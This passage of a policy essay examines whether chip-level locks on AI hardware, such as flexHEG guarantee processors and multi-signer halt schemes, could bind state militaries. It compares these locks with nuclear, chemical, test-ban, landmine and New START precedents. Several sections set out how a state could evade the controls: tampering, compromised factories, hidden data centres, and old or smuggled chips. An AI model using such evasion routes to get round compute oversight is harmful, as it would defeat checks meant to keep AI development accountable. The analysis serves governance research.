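Whether a chip runs can depend on the message it receives (*m*), the keys it holds (*k*) and other facts about it (*s*), such as its serial number, model or location. We can write this as a function *f*(*m*, *kᵢ*, *sᵢ*), which equals 1 if chip *i* runs and 0 if it stops. The control has the all-or-nothing property if, for every message anyone could send, the result is the same for every chip.

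The simplest way to treat every chip alike is to give them all the same keys and a check that uses no other information about the chip. The disc-encryption system AACS could not safely use the same keys everywhere because players have to contain secret keys, and anyone who extracted a shared one could unlock every disc. Chips that only check signatures avoid this risk because they hold public keys.

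Identical keys do not ensure equal treatment if the message can name a target. Browser updates can remove a particular certificate authority, and AACS discs carry lists of revoked drives and PC software. Signers could likewise send every chip a signed list of serial numbers and have only the listed chips stop. To prevent this, the check must reject any message that could identify a target, as a check that accepts only a week number does.

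A message can also identify an owner indirectly. If one company had bought nearly all of the model X chips, an order to stop model X would target that company, even though it might look like a safety measure. An order to stop every model except one could similarly exempt a ministry that used that model. The lock should therefore ignore model numbers and software versions as well as serial numbers.

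Designers who still wanted several sets of keys to guard against theft could reduce the risk of selective enforcement by assigning the sets to chips at random. If they divided a million chips among 100 sets, a ministry that bought 50,000 would have about 500 chips in each. Signers who approved only one set would release those 500 chips along with about 9,500 belonging to other owners. To own every chip in five sets, the ministry would have to swap about 47,500 of its chips with other owners, which would be hard to hide.

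The chips must also have no second way to receive permission, comparable to the encrypted military signal on GPS. An outside expert could send the same messages to a ministry's chip and a company's chip and confirm that they reacted alike. But the expert could not test a message signed with a secret key that only the ministry's chip accepted. To look for such a key, inspectors would have to study the chip's design and then check that the chips in the ministry's data centres matched it.

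## Can a hardware lock bind a state or its military?

Inspectors can compare a ministry's chips with the published design only if the ministry lets them in and shows them every chip. A defence ministry is the owner best able to avoid such checks. It has laboratories, a large budget and secrecy laws, and in a few countries it could order chips from a domestic factory. If Buterin's signers stopped signing, the ministry could try to defeat the lock, and a stronger lock would help against that. A stronger lock would not help if the ministry ran chips made before the scheme began, bought chips from a country outside the scheme, or had a factory make new ones without the lock.

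### The flexHEG design

The most detailed plan for a lock that could withstand a state builds on Dalrymple's idea of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could count the chip's operations, encrypt its output and sign statements about its work. For example, it could confirm that training a model took less than an agreed amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure. It could also enforce rules, such as blocking any training run above a limit.

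If sensors in the enclosure detected an intrusion, they would erase the secret keys inside, so the device could no longer sign statements that anyone would believe. They could also permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A remote trigger would let someone target a particular owner.

Rival governments would have to trust the same device, so its whole design would be open source so that anyone could check it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that reviewers might still miss a subtle weakness. They mention long-standing speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. In one of their solutions, two rival blocs each supply a guarantee processor, and the device locks if the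 two outputs differ. A bloc that had hidden a flaw in its own processor could not use it to exempt its army, because the other bloc's processor would still block the work. In their example, this might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the AI chip's cost. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure, or put one enclosure inside another.

The rules could be updated through new firmware, which chips would have to install regularly, perhaps every three months, or stop working. Each update would need signatures from all or a large majority of the participating states. Aarne and Petrie distinguish rules that bind every user equally from "discretionary" mechanisms, such as per-device licences, that let an authority restrict particular devices.

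Aarne and Petrie accept that a worldwide system for controlling compute could be abused. They would limit it to specialised AI chips and require several states to approve each rule. If the system also used operating licences, a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so all of them would have to agree to shut it down. This would protect well against targeted shutdowns, but a single friendly government could exempt a ministry from a halt by keeping its chips licensed.

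They also suggest that chips could always allow work in small clusters, as well as tasks that authorities have irrevocably approved. A permanent approval would reassure a hospital that its work could continue during a halt, but a defence ministry would also have good reason to obtain one beforehand.

### Defeating the lock

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) divides attackers into commercial firms, well-funded groups outside government, and states. Only states are likely to have the specialised laboratories needed to open and alter the best-protected chips. Ansari argues that altering thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for a state.

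That may underestimate a defence budget. If altering a chip cost, for illustration, $10,000, then altering 10,000 would cost $100 million, about the price of a modern fighter jet. Time could be a tighter limit than money. At 30 chips a day, a laboratory would need 11 months to alter 10,000 chips and about nine years for the 100,000 that a leading developer typically uses.

A state could avoid this slow work by compromising the design or the factory, which would affect a whole production run. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states. A flaw in the lock's software could be just as useful. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds such a flaw, unlocks a very large number of its own chips, and withholds its signature from any update that would restore the rules. The lock would then restrict its rivals but not the state itself. They think this possibility alone could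 make binding rules unacceptable to many important states.

Ansari concludes that the lock does not have to be unbreakable. Against firms and smaller groups, it should make cheating cost more than complying. Against states, it should be tamper-evident, meaning that an attack leaves traces inspectors can find later. This exposes an exemption instead of preventing it, so inspectors must have access to the chips.

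### Checking a sample of chips

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country declares a million AI chips and its defence ministry has altered 1 per cent of them. If inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that all are unaltered is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. They would need almost the same sample size for a country with ten million chips if the same share were altered.

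Smaller violations are harder to catch. If the ministry had altered only 0.1 per cent of the chips, or 1,000, a sample of 300 would have a 26 per cent chance of including one, and inspectors would need to check about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance. Alternatively, they could check 300 every month, which would give them a 97 per cent chance over a year if the ministry kept using the altered chips. If inspectors recognised only half of the altered chips they examined, their chance of catching the larger violation with 300 checks would fall from 95 to 78 per cent.

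Aarne and Petrie also suggest testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices at the factory. This would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one device from an altered batch of 1,000, but less than a 10 per cent chance for a batch of 100. They would send each customer a random selection of devices, so that a ministry could not arrange to receive the altered ones.

The calculation holds only if inspectors can sample from all the chips. If the ministry can bar inspectors from one classified building, it can put its 10,000 altered chips there, and the inspectors will find nothing wrong with the other 990,000. Sampling declared chips also cannot reveal an undeclared site.

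A government might also report chips as lost and secretly move them to such a site. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem" and suggest refusing operating licences to the missing chips. Buterin's signers could not stop only those chips, but a halt of all chips would stop them too, unless somebody had broken their locks.

### What is ready now

Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on AI hardware. Several have more than one rating because a simple version is ready long before one that could resist someone determined to cheat.

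| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' billing records; recognising AI training on cooperative clouds; rough power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; suspension of cloud accounts; export controls; licensing based on developers' reports; restrictions on chipmaking equipment |
| Near-term: engineering but no basic research | Recognising training that somebody is trying to disguise; power monitoring that can identify AI; identity checks on cloud customers; software that checks a chip's location; chip registries; attestation, meaning signed proof of a device's state, using existing commercial features; external limits on cluster size; full oversight of chip production |
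| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip; tamper-resistant location checks; private proof of what a chip is running; proof of how a developer trained a model; flexHEG statements; attestation that can resist states; hardware off-switches; remote disablement; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | Joint cryptographic control of training runs by several parties; network limits built into chips; political acceptance of remote disablement |

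Buterin's proposal most resembles an off-switch combined with joint control by several parties. The off-switch still needs research, and joint control is speculative. Ansari notes that nobody has fabricated Petrie's off-switch or a flexHEG, or tested either against physical attack. Joint control has no prototype, and its advocates have not settled who would choose the signers or what should happen if one fails to respond.

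The tools in the top row mostly rely on cooperation. For example, software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Cloud companies' records do not cover a ministry's own data centre. Physical inspection is the main exception, since it could work in a military facility with today's technology if the military let inspectors in.

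These ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and secret programmes could be further ahead. They also mostly concern training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a companion taxonomy, covers another 20 mechanisms for governing AI while it is running. These would matter if a ministry had finished training its model before the halt.

### Verifying the work of a data centre

Researchers are also developing equipment that could monitor existing data centres without new chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every wire that carries information between a group of AI chips and the outside world. The taps would record hashes of all the data passing through. An auditor could later pick one of these hashes and demand the original data. The operator could not substitute more innocent data, because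 its hash would not match.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which the operator's data goes to a secure checking environment rather than directly to the auditor. The environment repeats some of the computation, compares the results and discloses only an answer in an agreed format. No digital component has to be trusted by both sides, because cross-checks and physical monitoring protect against a compromised component. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the repeated computation, but they are still too slow for the largest models.

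*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* assumes that states may cheat and that both sides have the most advanced hacking abilities in the world. It aims to make secret work either very likely to be detected or too small to matter. The taps it proposes would also work on chips with no lock, including old ones. But they can only reveal a violation, so somebody else would have to stop it, and a hidden data centre would have no taps.

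The equipment is not ready. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* calls for demonstrations, starting with data centres that only run finished models, and for an assessment of whether manufacturers could produce enough taps that can handle heavy data-centre traffic. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a review posted on 1 December by a non-expert, David (in Somerville) (2026), concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, though better tools would let the data centres reopen.

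AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It argues that inspectors working alongside a laboratory's employees, with access to its hardware and research projects, could already make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. That is plausible for a company whose staff can talk freely to inspectors, but much less so for a military laboratory where talking to them would be a crime.

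### What a military might agree to prove

Aarne and Petrie think flexHEGs could be especially useful in military data centres, because the owner has so much to keep secret. The facility could stay cut off from outside networks and release only short signed statements, for example that it had kept every training run below an agreed limit. They think using flexHEGs to enforce rules in selected data centres would add little, because an owner willing to break the rules openly could move the work to ordinary chips.

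They also consider putting flexHEGs into weapons, an idea they call speculative. A drone could carry one to prove that it needs human approval before it attacks. But the chip would have trouble distinguishing a drone dropping packages from one dropping bombs, and an army might replace it with an unrestricted chip when a war began.

A leading state might instead offer what Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee, a commitment that its AI work will not threaten other states' security. For example, it might promise not to develop technology that would undermine their nuclear deterrents. Aarne and Petrie think this would be extremely hard to verify in the long run, because the threatening technology might be unforeseen. Countries that are behind might prefer to demand limits on AI early, while they still have the military and economic strength to bargain.

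Sovereignty is also an argument against locks. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote disablement, because it would give the few chip-producing states, above all the United States, power over essential infrastructure. Under Buterin's scheme, nobody could shut down one importing country alone, but its army would still need permission from foreign bodies every week.

### Old and foreign chips

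Even if every new chip had a perfect lock, a ministry could still use old ones. Aarne and Petrie propose using manufacturers' records to take a census of existing chips, then carrying out inspections and adding flexHEG features where possible. They expect high coverage because a few multinational companies own most of the chips. But they concede that a government could press companies to falsify their records, and that it would be very hard to prove that a government had no secret data centre.

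Even a very thorough census could miss a dangerous number of chips. Missing one in 1,000 of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted would leave out about 20,000. If those chips performed like H100s, they could carry out 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked American executive order, in just under five months.

A ministry could also buy chips abroad. After the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023, buyers turned from legal loopholes to widespread smuggling, according to Aarne and Petrie. A smuggled chip with an intact lock would stay locked, so a ministry that wanted to escape a halt would look for a producer that did not use the lock.

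China is the state most likely to avoid a hardware lock by making its own chips. Export controls have already pushed Chinese organisations towards Huawei's Ascend chips. Ansari cites conflicting assessments of China's progress. One describes Chinese manufacturers as "generations behind" in the machines that print the finest circuits, and another puts complete independence years if not decades away. A more recent one describes Chinese chips as approaching parity with recent Western designs. The first two concern self-sufficiency, which a military may not need. It could use more chips that are slower, though this would take more electricity.

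Ansari also discusses a model in which very strict export controls backfire by encouraging a rival to develop its own industry. A lock that China regarded as American could have the same effect. If China joined the scheme as an equal partner, it would have less reason to build an alternative.

Any state that can produce chips could leave the scheme by making unlocked ones. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that even binding rules could not hold such a state permanently. The exit would be gradual, giving others time to react, and no state yet has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. If the American defence department wanted a secret exemption, ordering a batch of unlocked chips from a domestic factory under a classified contract would be easier than leaving the scheme. Foreign observers might notice, but only if the government had allowed them into the factory.

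The supply of chips also limits how long a lock could remain useful. Ansari cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. If the work had begun in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, it would finish between late 2031 and 2034. The concentration of chip manufacturing erodes by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one.

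### Finding hidden data centres

A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. A hundred thousand of them would use 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes do. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example would use 28 megawatts, about as much as a large factory.

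Ansari rates power monitoring as ready for finding large clusters, and notes that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. But a power meter cannot distinguish AI training from climate modelling, and no published study has measured how often power-based detection gives false alarms. Without that figure, nobody can estimate how many suspicious buildings inspectors would have to visit to find one used for AI training.

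A ministry could also divide the work among smaller sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on computers spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and it is unclear whether the method can scale to match them.

Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to fill some of the gaps. Agencies could study satellite images, investigate possible front companies, and notice when a country's AI researchers suddenly change their behaviour. Intelligence agencies have found undeclared nuclear facilities before.

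The location of the NSA's data centre in Utah is public, and its planned power supply of 65 megawatts would run more than 40,000 H100s, but outsiders do not know what its computers do. A military that already has large classified data centres could continue a forbidden project in one of them without building anything that would show up in satellite images.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

The United States has put locks on its own military's nuclear weapons before. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In late 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, in some places with a single American sentry guarding them. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. American commanders above unit level held the codes and would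 release them after the president authorised their use.

Many officers disliked the idea. They feared that in a war the code might not reach them, especially if the enemy had destroyed a headquarters or cut communications, and that their weapons would then be useless. The locks spread slowly to other forces, and the Navy kept them off the warheads of its submarine missiles. Officers whose air defences ran on AI could raise a similar objection to a chip lock, because the week's signatures might fail to arrive.

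Bruce Blair, a launch officer for Minuteman nuclear missiles in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had defeated a related safeguard. He said Strategic Air Command set the codes that unlocked the missiles for launch to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. He recalled that the crews' checklist included making sure the dials showed only zeros. The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile. If Blair was right, the lock worked, but the service it was supposed to restrain had made it useless by choosing a code its crews knew.

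Buterin's scheme would avoid that weakness by giving the keys to outside bodies. But nuclear locks are a weak precedent for this, because they let a president control American officers and allied forces, and no foreign body has ever held the codes to America's own arsenal. The closest parallel to an army with locked chips is the allied air forces in Europe, which accepted a code held by the United States because it supplied the bombs. Britain made its own bombs and did not put coded locks on them. The BBC's Newsnight reported in 2007 that the Royal Air Force had secured its last ones with a simple key until it retired them in 1998.

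### Which exemptions would remain

If the keys to a chip lock were held abroad, a ministry could no longer use the easiest exemption when a halt began, which is to ask an official at home for a licence to keep unaltered locked chips running. The ministry could still try altering the chips, but doing so in large numbers would be slow, and it would be risky if inspectors could examine any chip they chose.

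A state could still exempt its military by keeping old chips out of the census, finding a foreign producer or ordering an unlocked batch, and then running the chips where inspectors could not go. In most cases this would take months or years of preparation, during which rivals might notice. But the United States and China are best able to do this, so the lock would probably bind a smaller country's army more tightly than either of theirs.

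## What does arms control show about binding militaries?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also openly binds smaller countries' armies more tightly than the strongest ones. Several other treaties put the same duties on every member's military. Comparing them suggests when powerful states accept equal rules and how they later escape them.

### Five exempt states

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, signed in 1968 and published by UNODA, identifies the states it exempts by a past action rather than by name. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so, and no other country can ever qualify. An AI treaty could similarly exempt any laboratory that had trained a model above a certain size before 2027. The exemption would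 look like a rule about an activity, but everyone would know which laboratories it covered.

All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They must also accept safeguards, the inspections and records the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. In May 2023, 182 states had comprehensive agreements, which cover all of a state's nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements* page.

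The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. Each has made a "voluntary offer" of some civil facilities, and the agency selects a few of them to inspect. Hiroshima for Global Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, lists ten for 2022: three each in France and Britain, two in China, and one each in Russia and the United States. The five may also withdraw material from inspection, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

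According to *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, a page by Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, the offers were made in response to fears that inspections would put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. They were never a check on the five arsenals, since even a complete account of the material in an American civil store would reveal nothing about American warheads.

Other countries still had reasons to join. Article IV confirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology and promises them help with it, and Article VI commits all members to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament. A country without the bomb also had good reason to want inspectors in its neighbours' reactors. Some, such as West Germany and Japan, had a nuclear-armed ally that promised to protect them.

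The promise to negotiate has no deadline. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which a majority of members could have extended it for only a limited time and used the next renewal to press for negotiations. They gave up that option in 1995 by extending the treaty indefinitely. Amendments need the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states, so the other members cannot remove the exemption without those states' consent. This makes the exempt states part of the update authority, in the terms used for chips.

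### The waiver for India

India has never joined the NPT. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions for nuclear sales. In 1992 its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries with comprehensive safeguards, but exempted the five nuclear-weapon states. India did not qualify because it kept its weapons programme closed to inspectors.

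The United States wanted to trade with India anyway, partly because it saw India as a counterweight to China. On 6 September 2008 the group's 45 members agreed by consensus to waive the condition for India alone. India had promised to separate its civil and military facilities, put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards and continue its voluntary halt on nuclear tests.

Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted until the last days, and any one of them could have blocked the waiver. The group in effect used a 45-of-45 rule, which is far stricter than any considered earlier for chip signers. Unanimous support for such a controversial exception would have been very unlikely if each member had decided independently, but the strongest member was pressing all the others.

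The waiver did bring inspectors into reactors that India might otherwise have kept closed to them. But Pakistan, which also had nuclear weapons and was outside the NPT, wanted similar terms. The suppliers had a reason to refuse, since A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. China sold Pakistan two more reactors anyway, arguing that they came under an agreement it had made before joining the group.

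### Equal duties under the chemical weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same ban to every member. In Article I, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, each member undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, keep or use chemical weapons. Almost every country has joined, including all five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel has signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.

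The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts toxic chemicals by purpose rather than by owner. Members may use them for industry, medicine and protection against chemical attack, so an army may make a small amount of nerve agent to test its gas masks. However, no member may hold more than a tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for all permitted purposes combined. These exceptions do not favor powerful countries, because the limit is the same for the United States as for Luxembourg.

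Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare any chemical weapons and related facilities they have had since 1946, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a summary by India's national authority (NACWC). They must also declare civilian plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then make routine visits to the declared sites.

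Eight countries declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons between them. Russia and the United States owned over nine-tenths of this, so the equal rule required the two strongest militaries to destroy the most. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) reports that members finished destroying all declared stockpiles that July.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allowed no extension beyond April 2012 for destroying declared stockpiles, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Other members tolerated the delays, probably because the destruction was expensive, dangerous and visibly under way.

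Chemical weapons that one country abandoned in another come under separate rules. Japan has still not destroyed all the chemical weapons its army left in China during the Second World War. According to the Chinese delegation quoted in Xinhua's *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026), Japan has missed four deadlines and may miss a fifth in 2027.

### Inspections on demand

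Inspectors on routine visits cannot find a site that a government has not declared, so the convention lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, including military bases. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* requires that the inspected country receive at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border or airport.

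The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to block an inspection request that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Blocking it takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If the council is divided or does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. A powerful country would therefore need to win over most of the council to block an inspection of itself.

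The inspected country can still protect unrelated secrets through "managed access". It may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and ask the inspectors to choose a sample of rooms at random. The country has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive on its territory to let them into the site. Chemical traces often survive that long, so the inspectors can still learn something.

The managed-access measures also include logging off computers. This is sensible at a chemical site, where the computers may hold unrelated military secrets, but in a data centre the inspectors would be there to check the computers themselves. If an army could log off its AI chips and remove their records before an inspection, inspectors would find very little, so they would need records that the army could not erase.

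### How states have escaped the chemical ban

Congress gave the United States an exemption that the Chemical Weapons Convention rules out. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the president refuse any inspection in the United States that might threaten national security. It also forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. The convention itself gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection and does not allow reservations to its articles.

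No country is known to have requested a challenge inspection anywhere, so no U.S. president has had to refuse one. The procedure is hard to stop once it starts, but governments may be reluctant to start it. An accuser might have to reveal how it learned about a suspicious site. If the inspectors found nothing, the suspect would look innocent and might request an inspection in return.

Russia's case illustrates this reluctance. In 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. The following year someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England with a Novichok nerve agent, a type developed in the Soviet Union. In 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a similar agent. The OPCW confirmed the type of poison in both cases but did not rule on who was responsible. Britain blamed the Russian state for the Skripal attack, and Russia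 denied responsibility.

In October 2021 Britain and 44 other countries put formal questions to Russia about Navalny under Article IX, which requires an answer within ten days. Fifty-five countries issued a joint statement at the members' annual conference that year, according to The Trench's *OPCW*. None of them requested a challenge inspection. An inspection might have achieved little, since a few grams of nerve agent are easy to move. But other members voted Russia off the Executive Council in 2023.

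Syria had a much larger secret. It joined in 2013 under Russian and American pressure, to avert air strikes after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus (Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026)). Its government declared chemical weapons at 26 locations (Associated Press, 2026) and gave up the declared stockpile. From 2014 the OPCW could not confirm that the declaration was complete. In 2021, after investigators had found the Syrian air force responsible for several attacks, members voted 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights, including its vote.

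The OPCW found the missing weapons only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 inspectors discovered dozens of bombs and rockets, some of them types used in earlier attacks. The new government had helped with 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria then declared another production plant, two storage sites and a previously unknown nerve-agent ingredient. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026) reports that inspectors had confirmed the destruction of 42 bombs by September. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW still doubted that his country could ever produce a completely accurate declaration (Flatoff, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026).

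Syria was a fairly weak state under intense suspicion, and it still hid weapons from experienced inspectors for more than a decade. An army with secret AI chips would have similar advantages as long as its government controlled access to buildings and documents.

Syria and Russia also faced different consequences, although they had the same duties. Syria lost its vote, while Russia lost an election and kept its other rights. The evidence partly explains the difference, since OPCW investigators had formally blamed Syrian forces for attacks, but Russia is also much more dangerous to confront.

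### A monitoring network for everyone

Nuclear tests are easier to detect from abroad because the shock waves from a large explosion cross borders. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, bans every nuclear explosion, whoever carries it out. Its organisation in Vienna is building a network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, most of which already work. The stations detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and airborne radioactive particles. The network detected all of North Korea's declared tests, starting in 2006 with one of less than a kiloton.

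The seismic network that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot exclude one country's explosions. Waves from a test in Nevada reach the same instruments as waves from a test in North Korea, and every country that has signed the treaty can receive the data. Anyone trying to hide a test would have to interfere with many stations in different countries.

The countries that host the stations do control their own equipment. Within days of a deadly explosion at a Russian missile range in August 2019, four Russian stations that monitor radioactive particles stopped sending data. Other stations had already recorded the blast, but the missing data might have helped to identify what exploded. A country can therefore make its tests harder to observe, even though it cannot switch off the stations in other countries.

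Very small explosions are also hard to detect, particularly in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. The United States has accused China of resuming nuclear tests, and officials from the two countries met quietly in 2026 to discuss the allegations, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). If the treaty were in force, members could request an on-site inspection to help settle such a dispute, but at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to vote for it. This reverses the default in the chemical convention, so a country could block an inspection by persuading 22 members to abstain.

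The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force because it requires ratification by 44 named countries, which gives each of them a veto. The negotiators chose countries that had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the negotiations. Eight have never ratified it: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it wanted to match the American position.

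The test-ban treaty's entry-into-force rule prevents it from binding weaker countries while the strongest remain free to test, but it also lets a single required country's refusal keep the treaty from legally binding anyone. A chip treaty that took effect only after every major chip-producing country joined would have the same problem. Its members could still build the monitoring equipment before it took effect, as the test-ban organisation has done.

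### Leaving the landmine ban

The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines applies equally to all its members. During the negotiations, the United States asked for changes, including an exception for its mines in Korea. The other countries refused, and President Clinton did not sign. Russia and China also stayed out. Refusing to exempt the strongest militaries kept the rule the same for every member, but left those militaries free to use mines.

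That became a serious problem for Russia's neighbours after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the convention in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. They wanted the option of using mines to slow a Russian invasion. Norway stayed in, although it also borders Russia.

Members of the convention can leave six months after giving notice, but a member that is at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine, already at war, could not use this exit and announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention instead. The convention has no provision for suspension. The drafters had anticipated that armies would most want to leave during a war, but had no practical way to hold Ukraine to its promise.

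North Korea's departure from the NPT was more dangerous. The country announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon less than four years later. The treaty required only three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that justified leaving.

### The end of New START

From 2011, New START placed equal limits on the nuclear arsenals of the United States and Russia, the world's two largest. Each country could deploy no more than 1,550 warheads under the treaty's counting rules, on at most 700 missiles and bombers. Each could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year and received regular data about the other's weapons.

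The checks under New START failed before the treaty ended. The United States and Russia stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months.

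When those six months were over, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should already have begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

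The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association reports that their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that they set no timetable. Their declaration also called for state officials to have immunity from prosecution by the International Criminal Court (Associated Press' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026)).

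### Which features go with equal treatment?

The table compares the five treaties. "Default" means what happens if members cannot agree on anything new.

| Treaty | Treatment of the strongest militaries | Military value of the weapon or activity | Main way of checking | Default | Notice needed to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Five states exempt | Very high | IAEA inspections, mainly in other states | Exemption continues | 3 months |
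| Chemical Weapons Convention | Equal duties | Low for states with better weapons | Routine and challenge inspections | Requested inspection goes ahead | 90 days |
| Test-ban treaty | Equal duties, not yet in force | High for new nuclear states, lower for experienced ones | Worldwide sensors | Treaty stays out of force | 6 months |
| Landmine convention | Equal duties, but the three strongest never joined | Low in peacetime, higher beside a hostile army | Members' own reports | Ban continues | 6 months, but not during a war |
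| New START | Equal limits for two states | Very high | Inspections, data exchanges and satellites | Treaty expires | 3 months |

A weapon's military value seems to matter most. The United States and Russia could give up nerve gas because they had nuclear weapons and powerful conventional forces. They have not come close to giving up nuclear weapons. New START set equal limits on the two countries' nuclear weapons, but it left each able to destroy the other, and it applied only to them, and their arsenals were already similar.

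Ease of verification matters less than one might expect. The test ban probably has the best detection system of the five, yet it is not in force. The landmine convention has weak checks, but most members destroyed their stockpiles. Poor verification can still give opponents a strong argument. When the US Senate rejected the test ban in 1999, many senators doubted that the detection system would catch very small tests.

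An automatic procedure helps only if nobody has to take a political risk to start it. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a challenge inspection hard to block, but its members have never requested one. The test-ban treaty's seismic stations record explosions whether or not anyone has made an accusation.

To leave any of these treaties, a state need do little more than give written notice and wait. Members of the chemical convention also restrict trade in listed chemicals with outsiders, so a government that left could hurt its own chemical industry. That may help explain the convention's wide membership, but so may the low military value of the weapons. Five treaties are too few to separate these influences.

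### How AI chips compare

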